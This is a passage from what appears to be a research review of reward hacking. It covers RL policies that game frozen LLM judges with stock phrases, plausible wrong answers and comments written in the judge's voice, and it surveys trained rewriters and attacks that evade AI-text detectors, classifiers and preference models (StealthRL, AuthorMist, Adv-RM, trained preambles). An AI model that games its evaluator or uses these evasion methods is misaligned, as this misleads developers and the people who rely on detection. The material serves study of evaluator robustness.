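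The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both easy and hard problems, but they accepted ordinary answers more often on easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about two-thirds of all responses to easy problems and about a fifth of those to hard ones. GRPO gives more weight to a success when few others in the group succeed, so an accepted trick earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

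A pattern also becomes more common during training only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response. A trick that works 60% of the time spreads if honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, but not if they succeed 65% of the time. With this comparison included, Lyu and colleagues' score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did. However, the two sets came largely from different collections of problems, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

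The order of problems may matter for the same reason. In *SimHack*'s programming experiments, training that moved from easy to difficult problems led to hacking earlier than many other orders did. This may be because the difficult problems then come together late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with a trick the policy has already found.

### Later takeovers and blocked patterns

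Exposure describes the starting policy, so it cannot predict what happens after the first takeover. In the run with the boast and the promise of proof, the judge accepted the boast 61% of the time. Once boasts filled most of each group, the average response also succeeded about 61% of the time, so a boast no longer had an advantage, but a promise of proof, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, still did. The promise of proof became established at step 70 and had replaced the boast by step 300. In a second run with the same two patterns, the promise of proof had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the boast stayed. Six runs had a second takeover, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

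Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do on discovering a flaw. Exposure predicted which remaining pattern would win in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for the policy's ordinary responses, so the policy had little to gain from using it. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original winner, the first takeover came only 10 and 20 steps later. Patching one flaw therefore gained very little time while the policy could still find others.

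### Wrong answers that look right

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, planted no tricks. Wang first taught two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to write solutions to GSM8K problems, then trained them with GRPO against a frozen judge. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward came from the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge and measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems.

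| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2, 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, never rose more than four points above its starting level, and under the weaker judges it fell substantially. Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they declined, but Wang's mostly did not improve first. Wang had calibrated each judge at the start by adjusting its scores to match the starting policies' real success rates. Agnihotri and Kapoor also calibrated their judge, and their policy did improve,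 so calibration at the start cannot fully explain their success.

On the training problems, the smaller policy's accuracy under a 3-billion-parameter judge rose from 24% to 39%, which might have persuaded a developer watching only those problems that all was well. During training, the policy samples its words at random. In the four combinations that Wang checked, most of the rise came from these samples converging on the answers that the policy already gave when it always chose its most probable next token. Accuracy hardly changed when the policy always chose that token, which is how Wang tested it on the held-out problems.

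Wang repeated the training with the correct answers in place of the judge to test whether the recipe could teach the policies anything. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge had been the obstacle for that policy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which chance could explain, so its failure to improve may have little to do with the judge. Its collapse to 2% or 9% under the weakest judges does have to do with the judge, because the policy kept its accuracy when the reward came from the correct answers.

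The accepted errors looked like ordinary schoolwork mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1. Wang and an AI assistant read 220 accepted answers from across the experiments. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. None relied on a special word or symbol to fool the judge. In most combinations, the errors that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not.

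Weak policies make errors like these all the time, so experimenters don't need to plant them. At the start, about 76% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted about 26% of the wrong ones. With 64 answers per step, that is roughly 13 undeserved rewards per step, compared with the roughly two that Lyu and colleagues' patterns needed. The comparison is loose, since "wrong solution" covers many mistakes and Wang's judges gave graded rewards, but it helps explain why these policies found the flaw right away.

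### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Wang designed the experiment to settle a dispute about what determines how quickly a policy learns to hack its judge. One view is that the speed depends on the gap in ability between the two, so a judge much more capable than the policy should take longer to hack. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The other view is that the speed depends on the judge's own ability, whatever policy it is judging.

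Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems against a smaller frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy started slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell from a peak of about 73%. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it sooner. This change both lowered the judge's ability and widened the policy's lead, so either effect could explain why the hacking began sooner.

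To separate the effects of a judge's ability and its lead over the policy, Wang compared cases in which they predict different outcomes. Wang measured ability by how often the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, and lead by comparing this figure with the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, while a 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. The smaller judge's rejection rate for wrong answers halved after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge, although the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long if the lead determined how long a judge lasts. In a second comparison, the rate halved after 19 steps for the judge with the bigger lead and 37 for the one with the smaller lead.

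The evidence across all 12 combinations is less decisive. Better judges ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Neither the judge's ability nor its lead was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking, and the data could not show that one mattered more than the other. Wang also tried to predict the outcome for three new judges from measurements taken before training. Ranking the judges by ability gave the right order, but a random guess would do that one time in six.

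Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. This design has therefore barely tested the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is clearly more capable than its judge. The evidence favours the judge's own ability as an explanation for how deep the hacking goes, but doesn't settle what determines its speed. Judges of similar size can also differ in ability. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training against the smaller policy cut the rejection rate for wrong answers by 37% in one model family, 67% in another and 85% in a third.

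### Stock phrases and plausible errors

Wang's result may differ from that of Huang and colleagues, whose more accurate judge was the one that failed, because the two experiments involved different kinds of hack. Developers measure accuracy on answers that look nothing like a lone "{", so a judge can score well and still mishandle the symbol. These tests do contain plausible errors, so a judge that scores well should catch more of them. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse-than-chance predictor of which stock phrases a policy would exploit.

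Stock phrases are easier to deal with once noticed, because a glance at the outputs shows that something is wrong and a short rule can recognise them. Finding a plausible error requires checking the work. Plausible errors may also fool judges that took no part in the training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own GSM8K answers and learn from its verdicts, while discouraging it from reasoning at length. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A 14-billion-parameter judge then accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57% before the training. Wang found weaker transfer. Errors that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge hardly worked on a Llama judge, and those that had fooled larger judges worked only in part.

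Difficulty matters for plausible errors because, as Zhou points out, the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. If a model is right 20% of the time, the gap can be as large as 80 points. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was about 9 points.

Policies can combine the two kinds. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without debate, the policy wrote a full solution and added comments in the judge's voice, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was less than a third complete.

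### From mathematics to prose

Experiments with prose need another way to tell real quality from a trick. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to follow written instructions and answer health questions. They planted the flaws in the judging instead of the policy. One judge graded each answer against a list of criteria, and a second added a bonus if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise, good wishes or a set layout. The grade without the bonus was their measure of quality.

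Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. In the instruction task, the policy exploited the bonus for particular words from step 116, for layout from step 301 and for self-praise from step 478. In two of the eight combinations of task and feature, it never found the bonus, possibly because it almost never produced the feature. The policy found the bonus sooner for features that appeared more often in good answers early in training. The favoured words were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, so the policy kept producing them as it improved. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning the task initially discouraged it. Six cases of hacking are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a policy writing prose exploits a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature tends to accompany good writing.

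This matters for rewriters because their most likely tricks, such as a line of empty praise, appear in otherwise decent descriptions. A developer could estimate such a line's exposure by counting how often the untrained rewriter adds it and measuring how much it changes the score when inserted into otherwise unchanged listings. Lyu and colleagues tested their formula only on problems with whole-number answers and yes-or-no verdicts, so it might predict less well for rewriters. Their finding about difficulty suggests watching the listings that honest rewriting rarely lifts into the top ranks.

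Plausible errors could be a bigger problem in prose than in mathematics. A judge can redo the sum about Randy's pictures and find that the total is 41, but no calculation would show that the toaster's guarantee was invented. Kenton and colleagues also expect judges to have more trouble with subjective tasks, because there is no objective answer to test a persuasive argument against. Researchers would have no answer key either. Wang could show that accuracy had stalled by comparing numbers, but a similar study of product descriptions would have to check every claim against the original and ask shoppers whether the new version had helped them.

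## Rewriters trained against text classifiers and AI-text detectors

Most of the experiments so far trained models to write from scratch, whereas attacks on text classifiers use models trained to rewrite a given text. The classifier stays frozen, and success is easy to count because the classifier's label either changes or doesn't. For example, the rewriter receives a film review that the classifier correctly labels negative, and it succeeds if the classifier labels the new version positive.

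These rewriters are meant to fool the evaluator, so the attacker's main concern is preserving the text's meaning. If the rewriter turns a negative film review into one that praises the film, the classifier is right to change its label, and the attack has failed even though it counts as a success. Most designs therefore include an automated check on meaning, which the rewriter can also learn to exploit.

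### Early attacks on classifiers

An early example comes from Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*. Their rewriter was a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, that could replace words or misspell them. They first trained it on 5 million pairs of paraphrases, some with added misspellings, and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

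reward = (1 − P) + 0.5 × similarity in meaning + 0.25 × similarity in spelling

P is the probability that the classifier still assigns to the correct label. Two other trained networks supplied the similarity scores. The spelling term kept the edits small, which also limited how much the meaning could change.

Rewriting the texts lowered a film review classifier's accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5% and a news classifier's from 89% to about 25%. Before reinforcement learning, the same rewriter had lowered accuracy on film reviews only to about 56%, so roughly half of the fall came from training against the classifier. Vijayaraghavan and Roy then showed people 100 rewrites that the film review classifier had mislabeled. The sentiment people chose matched the original label 94.6% of the time, but they rated the rewrites' similarity to the originals at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the rewrites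 usually kept the reviewer's verdict but changed some of the other content.

In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) started from a pretrained paraphraser with roughly 220 million parameters and replaced the weighted sum with hard filters. A rewrite got zero reward if it probably contradicted the original, had an embedding similarity to it below 0.8, or was not acceptable English. Otherwise, the reward was 35 times the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, capped at 10.

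Even with these filters, the rewriter cut sentences down to a couple of words during training, or softened a bad review by adding "although" or "nonetheless". Roth and colleagues then limited changes in length and banned such contrast words. They did not block other tricks, including double negatives, added phone numbers and phrases switched into French. The finished rewriter still used stock phrases. Several of its versions of one negative film review ended with "but there is something", which keeps the complaint and hints at a compliment.

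The trained rewriter fooled the classifier on 85.5% of film reviews and 88.1% of financial news sentences, compared with at most 30.6% and 21.4% for the original paraphraser. These figures count a text as a success if any of 48 rewrites worked, and they come from the best of three training runs. On average, 19.6 of the 48 rewrites worked for a film review and 27.6 for a financial sentence. The strongest word-swapping attack had higher success rates, 93.9% and 91.2%, but needed about 1,000 queries or more per text.

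Three of the researchers then checked financial rewrites without knowing which method had produced them. Only 59% of the trained rewriter's successful examples had kept the original sentiment. In the rest, the classifier's new label may have been correct, so the success rate of 88.1% overstates how often the attack worked. In one clear success, the rewriter replaced "decreased" with "were limited" in a sentence about net sales, and the classifier's label changed from negative to neutral. The sentence still gave both sales figures, so a reader could see that sales had fallen.

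In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter to produce difficult examples for improving classifiers. Half of the reward was the drop in the classifier's confidence, and the other half came from a model that estimated whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other. They preferred this to embedding similarity, which can give a high score to pairs like "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop". Five classifiers labelled 35% to 42% of the rewrites correctly, compared with 63% to 90% of the paraphrases from a model without the reinforcement learning. Human annotators judged that 72% of 36 sampled rewrites kept the original sentiment.

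A rewrite can keep a text's sentiment but change its meaning. In one of Kassem and Saad's examples, a reviewer wrote that *The Bourne Identity* proves a fresh take is always possible. The rewrite still praises the film, but for proving that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel", which is close to the opposite point.

### Detectors and the 1% false-positive rate

AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Some are classifiers trained on labelled examples, such as the RoBERTa model that OpenAI trained to recognise GPT-2 output and released in 2019. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, use the probabilities that language models assign to the words in a text. Language models tend to choose words that other language models also rate as probable, so predictable wording suggests that a machine wrote the text. A rewriter trained against a detector receives machine-written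 text and earns a higher reward when the detector rates its version as more human.

The detector's owner has to choose a cut-off score above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower cut-off catches more machine-written texts but also wrongly flags more human ones. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set each cut-off so that 1% of human texts exceed it, then report the share of machine-written texts that exceed it, which is called the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high for a university, which would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 honest essays it checked. Vanderbilt University switched off its detector in 2023 over false positives at about this rate.

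Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text gets a more machine-like score than a random human-written one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, including ones that would flag half of all human-written texts, so it can be high even when a detector fails at the cut-offs people would use.

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write stories that the commercial detector Originality would classify as human-written. The detector's AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 89% to 32%, then to 23% after a second round of training.

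### From evasive writers to evasive rewriters

Nicks and colleagues trained a model that wrote from scratch, by sampling pairs of texts, marking the one in each pair that the detector rated as more human, and training on these pairs with DPO. Loosening the KL constraint led to over-optimisation. One model trained against the detector GPTZero reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.06, meaning that GPTZero nearly always rated the model's texts as more human than real human texts, but the texts were nonsense. Given the opening of a neuroimaging abstract, the model continued with text about lost British Army battalions in Singapore. Less extreme training did much less damage. GPT-4 rated one moderately trained model as slightly more fluent than the original, while human raters slightly favoured the original.

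The attack can also reach models too large for the attacker to train. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing the Machine*, trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against Fast-DetectGPT and used them to steer larger models. Their method, HUMPA, adjusts the large model's probabilities at every token:

new probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained small model's probability / original small model's probability)^α

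If training made the small model more likely to choose a word, the large model also becomes more likely to choose it, and α controls by how much. When a small model steered Mixtral, a larger open-weight model, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.26. This drop of about 70% was the largest average relative fall for any detector. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the AUROC of Binoculars fell only from 0.999 to 0.86.

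In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) used GRPO to train six copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite text, each against a different detector. Four of the detectors were commercial. The reward was one minus the detector's estimated probability that the rewrite was machine-written. It had no term for preserving meaning, so only a weak KL penalty kept the rewrites close to ordinary paraphrases.

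When David and Gervais tested the copies on 300 machine-paraphrased news summaries, each evaded the detector it was trained against on 92% to 100% of the texts. Average success across all six detectors ranged from 32% to 95%, depending on which detector supplied the reward. A copy trained by imitation, without detector feedback, averaged 65%. Rewriting by the copy trained against GPTZero increased the share of texts that OpenAI's old detector caught from 0% to 81%.

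The test favoured the rewriter by letting it produce eight versions of each passage and keep the one with the lowest detector score, and by judging success at each detector's usual cut-off rather than at a fixed false-positive rate. GPTZero missed 92% of the rewrites aimed at it, but its AUROC was 0.79, so it still tended to score human texts as more human than the rewrites. A stricter cut-off might have caught more rewrites but also wrongly flagged more human texts. The rewrites' embedding similarity to the originals was typically above 0.94, but David and Gervais noticed small changes of meaning, particularly in technical passages.

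### StealthRL

Ranganath and Ramesh designed StealthRL to address several of these gaps. They trained one rewriter against two detectors at once and tested it on two others, holding the false-positive rate constant. At test time, the rewriter produced only one version of each text, without access to a detector.

The rewriter has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 machine-written texts, using GRPO with groups of eight rewrites. The detection part of the reward weighted RoBERTa at 60% and Fast-DetectGPT at 40%. The test used 14,656 machine-written texts, with cut-offs set on 15,310 human texts. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate and includes an ordinary paraphrase by the untrained model for comparison.

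| Detector | Role | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Training | 0.203 | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Training | 0.388 | 0.148 | 0.002 |
| Binoculars | Held out | 0.367 | 0.158 | 0.002 |
| MAGE | Held out | 0.843 | 0.720 | 0.089 |
| Mean | | 0.450 | 0.284 | 0.024 |

Suppose a university receives 1,000 machine-written essays and 10,000 human-written ones. At the mean detection rates, the detectors would flag 450 of the machine-written essays before rewriting and 24 afterwards. They would also flag 100 human-written essays, so after rewriting, about four in five flagged essays would be human-written. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% increases the mean detection rate for the rewrites to only 7.6%. When Ranganath and Ramesh repeated the rewriting twice with different random choices, the results barely changed.

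The rewriter overshot human-like text. Binoculars' AUROC fell to 0.055, so in about 94% of random pairs the human text looked more machine-like than the rewrite. Perplexity also suggests an overshoot. It measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a value of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. Under GPT-2, the originals averaged 27 and the rewrites 149. In David and Gervais's news data, human texts typically scored between 50 and 75. A detector that also flagged unusually improbable text might catch many of these rewrites.

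### How much meaning was lost

StealthRL's similarity term, with its weight of 0.1, was unlikely to preserve the text's meaning. Ranganath and Ramesh weakened it further by rescaling the detection score so that one standard deviation of improvement added one point to the reward.

Ranganath and Ramesh compared the results with two other attacks. One was an AuthorMist model, this time with a single attempt per text. The other was based on *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), which uses a detector to guide an off-the-shelf model and involves no training. Ranganath and Ramesh's version sampled four paraphrases and used RoBERTa to choose one. A small OpenAI model graded 500 texts per method from 1 to 5 on writing quality and preservation of meaning.

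| | Ordinary paraphrase | Cheng and colleagues' method | AuthorMist | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean detection rate | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.203 | 0.024 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.901 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.829 | 0.316 |
| Perplexity | 25 | 28 | 19 | 149 |
| Judged quality | 3.78 | 3.77 | 3.15 | 2.51 |
| Judged meaning | 4.06 | 4.02 | 3.70 | 2.64 |

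The loss of meaning looks small by embedding similarity but severe by the entailment score, which takes the weaker of the two directions. StealthRL averages 2.64 for meaning on the judge's scale, where a 3 means that important details differ and a 2 means that the topic is the same but most of the meaning is gone. No people checked the rewrites, and an entailment model can score awkward wording as a change of meaning, so the extent of the loss is uncertain. Still, the entailment score and the judge's rating both put StealthRL far below an ordinary paraphrase. Ranganath and Ramesh accept that fidelity suffered, and describe StealthRL as a stress test for detectors, not as a paraphraser of equal quality.

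The published sample rewrites are much better than these averages suggest. In one, "the blood vessels dilate" becomes "blood vessels widen", and the rest of the passage about exercise is just as readable. A few very strange outputs could have raised the average perplexity, but they would not explain the low average grades.

Ranganath and Ramesh had earlier chosen the reward weights using a test on 1,000 machine-written texts. In that test, the version they selected had a similarity of 0.973, a perplexity of 32, a judged quality of 4.10 and a mean detection rate of 0.050 on the three detectors other than MAGE. In the final test, that detection rate was 0.002, but quality had fallen to 2.51. They caution that the two tests are not directly comparable. However, the larger set of texts in the final test probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because another test on the small selection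 setup also gave the rewriter a similarity of about 0.90.

If the earlier figures are right, a rewriter can lower the detection rate on those three detectors to 5% while writing about as well as an ordinary paraphraser. The paraphraser's rate on the same detectors was 14% in the final test. Most of the damage to the text would then have come from lowering the rate from 5% to almost zero. That would fit over-optimisation, but a single unexplained difference between two tests is weak evidence for it.

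### Whether the detectors were too easy to fool

StealthRL's final detection rate also looks more impressive because the detectors were already poor. At 1% false positives, they missed an average of 55% of the machine-written texts before any rewriting. The RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2's output, missed 80%. Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars with two GPT-2 models and got an AUROC of 0.71 on the original texts. Wang and colleagues ran it with newer 7-billion-parameter models and got between 0.94 and 1.00 on their own unmodified texts.

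Fast-DetectGPT shows a similar gap. Its AUROC was 0.66 on Ranganath and Ramesh's original texts but 0.95 in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which used 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents from another collection. Ordinary paraphrasing did not help those machine-written texts evade detection, as the AUROC was 0.96 afterwards. Because the experiments used different texts, the detectors' settings may explain only part of the gap. Still, a fall from 0.388 to 0.002 is weak evidence of how Fast-DetectGPT would do on texts it normally recognises.

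The most convincing evidence that evasion can transfer to a working detector comes from MAGE, which played no part in the training. It caught 84% of the original texts and 72% of the ordinary paraphrases, but missed 91% of StealthRL's rewrites. However, MAGE's developers released it with the benchmark that supplied the texts, so both the detector and the rewriter were tested on a familiar kind of text. MAGE's AUROC also stayed at 0.89, so it still ranked most rewrites as more machine-like than most human texts, but not by enough to pass a strict cut-off.

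Ranganath and Ramesh tested no commercial detectors. David and Gervais tested four in early 2025, but companies can retrain their products on the output of rewriting tools. *DAMAGE*, by Masrour, Emi and Spero, describes such an effort at Pangram, a detector company. They studied 19 rewriting tools, found that many existing detectors failed on their output, and trained a detector on text altered in similar ways. They then trained a model to evade their own detector and report that the detector remained effective. The company has an interest in that result, and an attack by its own staff is a weaker test than one by outsiders. Still, the result suggests that success against detectors from 2019, or even early 2025, does not reliably predict how a rewriter would perform against a detector whose developer has prepared for such attacks.

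## Rewriters trained against preference models, LLM judges and AI search engines

Text classifiers and AI-text detectors check for one property, such as whether a film review is negative or whether a machine wrote a text. Developers build preference models, LLM judges and AI search engines to favour good text, so a higher score from one of them could reflect a real improvement. In three projects from 2025, researchers trained small models against such evaluators, but only Wu and colleagues trained a rewriter, which rewrites existing web pages. Bukharin and colleagues trained a model that writes answers from scratch. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* describes models that write instructions for another model, which then writes the answer.

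### Answers that divide two preference models

Bukharin and colleagues call their method Adv-RM. It uses two preference models, one of which is the target, and trains an 8-billion-parameter policy to write answers that score well on the target and badly on the other. The target's average score for the starting model's answers to a prompt serves as a threshold. A new answer then earns

target score − λ × second score, if the target score is above the threshold, or

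target score − C, if it is not.

Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 8, 10 or 12. The constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. If the threshold is 0 and λ is 10, an answer that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 0.5 + 20 = 20.5, while an excellent answer that scores 2 on both gets 2 − 20 = −18. Above the threshold, lowering the second score by one point increases the reward ten times as much as raising the target score by one point. Adv-RM therefore searches for bad answers that the target rates above average, rather than for the highest possible target score.

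In a controlled test, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training comparisons. The target and the second model each had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same comparisons in different orders. Under the standard definition, an attack succeeds if the target scores the policy's answer above another answer that the gold model rates higher. This can happen by chance when two answers are almost equally good, so a strict definition requires the target to score the answer above the starting model's average while the gold model puts it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. The table shows success rates on 128 test prompts.

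| Method | Standard definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary policy trained three times too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Rewriting in another style, such as biblical prose | 0% | 0% |
| Using an answer to a different prompt | 0% | 0% |

Adv-RM generated only four answers per prompt and submitted the one on which the two preference models disagreed most, whereas the synonym and style attacks made 50 attempts per prompt. The over-trained policy was not trained to find serious flaws, and its answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Its 7.6% therefore shows how often a policy finds a serious flaw unintentionally.

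The reward needed both the unequal weights and the threshold. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, strict success on the training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the policy then wrote answers that both models scored badly.

They also attacked three large public preference models that were among the best on a standard benchmark. Four people compared 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method produced them, and two large language models judged 128 pairs. The percentages give the share of attacks that each judge confirmed.

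| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Bad answers that scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Answers that only repeated the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Long answers with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues summarise these results as success rates above 80%, but only five of the nine figures are that high. The 24% is hard to interpret because a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, which lowers the rate, and because the attack may also work on such judges. The human figures, which are the best evidence, are far above the 18% to 24% for ordinary over-trained policies. Training one adversarial policy took about 190 hours of computing on A100 chips, roughly the same as an ordinary training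 run.

### Whether the second model can stand in for quality

A low score from the second model could mean that the answer is bad or that the model is wrong. If the model were often wrong, Adv-RM would collect good answers that it had underrated. The human judgements largely rule this out, although the judges did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model. The second model in those attacks was the 70-billion-parameter one, which itself tends to overrate gibberish.

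A more serious problem is that Adv-RM cannot find flaws that the two models share. If both overrate confident answers, a confident but empty answer gets a high second score and therefore a low reward, so the policy learns to avoid it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters most when the two models were trained on the same comparisons, as in the controlled test. Large disagreements usually point to a bad answer, so the second model is a reasonable guide for a search, but the target model may still have many flaws even if the search finds none.

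*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) needs no second model because it makes every answer worthless from the start. A fixed random permutation replaces each token the policy writes with another, so the preference model receives nonsense. Before training, these texts scored −18.15 on average, and about 1% of them beat a reference answer written by GPT-5. After training, they averaged 43.78, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and all of them beat the reference. Adv-RM required only an above-average score, so it could not show that a bad text can score far above a good one. A rewriter that has to preserve a product description could not submit pure gibberish, but it could add a burst of gibberish to a long description, and a crude similarity check might not detect it.

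### Instructions that raise a judge's score

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* trains a small model to raise a judge's scores without editing the answers that the judge reads. The small model writes a preamble, a set of instructions that comes before a user's question. A frozen answering model reads both and writes an answer. The judge, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+, reads the question and the answer, writes a critique and gives a score from 1 to 10, which is the small model's reward.

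The small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, wrote two preambles for each training question. Their training minimised

[(s₁ − s₂) − β × (g₁ − g₂)]²

where s₁ and s₂ are the judge's scores for the two resulting answers. Each g is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the preamble has become since training began. The loss is zero when β × (g₁ − g₂) equals the difference in scores, which is also true of the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. The researchers set β to 0.03, so a preamble that earns one extra point should gain about 33 nats of log-probability over its rival. Such a weak penalty leaves a preamble free to stop resembling normal language. Training needed at most 128,000 calls to the judge, at a cost of about $500.

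The researchers tested the preambles on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions in eight fields, and compared them with five older tricks. The older tricks were padding the answer, claiming that most people would give it top marks, adding an invented book citation, presenting it as the polished version of an earlier draft, and appending a four-word phrase found by searching for words that raise scores.

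| Answering model | No attack | Best older trick | Trained preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.93 |
| Command R, 35B | 7.83 | 7.95 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 8.06 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

The weakest answering model gained 0.64 points and the strongest gained 0.16 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.59). The researchers had tuned their settings only on the weakest model, which may explain part of the difference.

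The gains were also uneven across fields. Command R7B's average score in mathematics rose from 3.43 to 6.51, which accounts for about 60% of the model's total gain. Coding and reasoning account for most of the rest. Its writing score, which already averaged 8.63, did not rise.

### Did the answers get better?

Mathematics questions have correct answers, so they can show whether the preambles really improved the responses. Across the three answering models, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 45.9% without the preambles and 44.2% with them. The judge still raised its scores, even though it had the correct answers. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. Command R7B answered 7 without a preamble and 10 with one, but the second response had numbered headings and a separate conclusion. The researchers suspect that the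 tidier layout alone may account for the extra points.

People with relevant expertise then rated all of Command R7B's answers without knowing which had used a preamble. Their average rating was 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them, while the judge's average for the same model had risen by 0.64. This suggests that the preambles raised the judge's scores without making the answers better. The evidence is less complete for the two larger answering models, because people did not rate their answers and the accuracy figures combine all three models. The ratings could also have missed a small improvement.

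The preambles written by the Command models look like ordinary study advice, such as to read the question carefully and show each step. Those from the Llama model repeat a phrase over and over or, when the model had not seen the question, consist of meaningless strings of letters, yet they still raised the scores. Random strings of the same length did not, so something specific to the trained preambles changed how the answering model wrote.

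### Transfer and detection of the preambles

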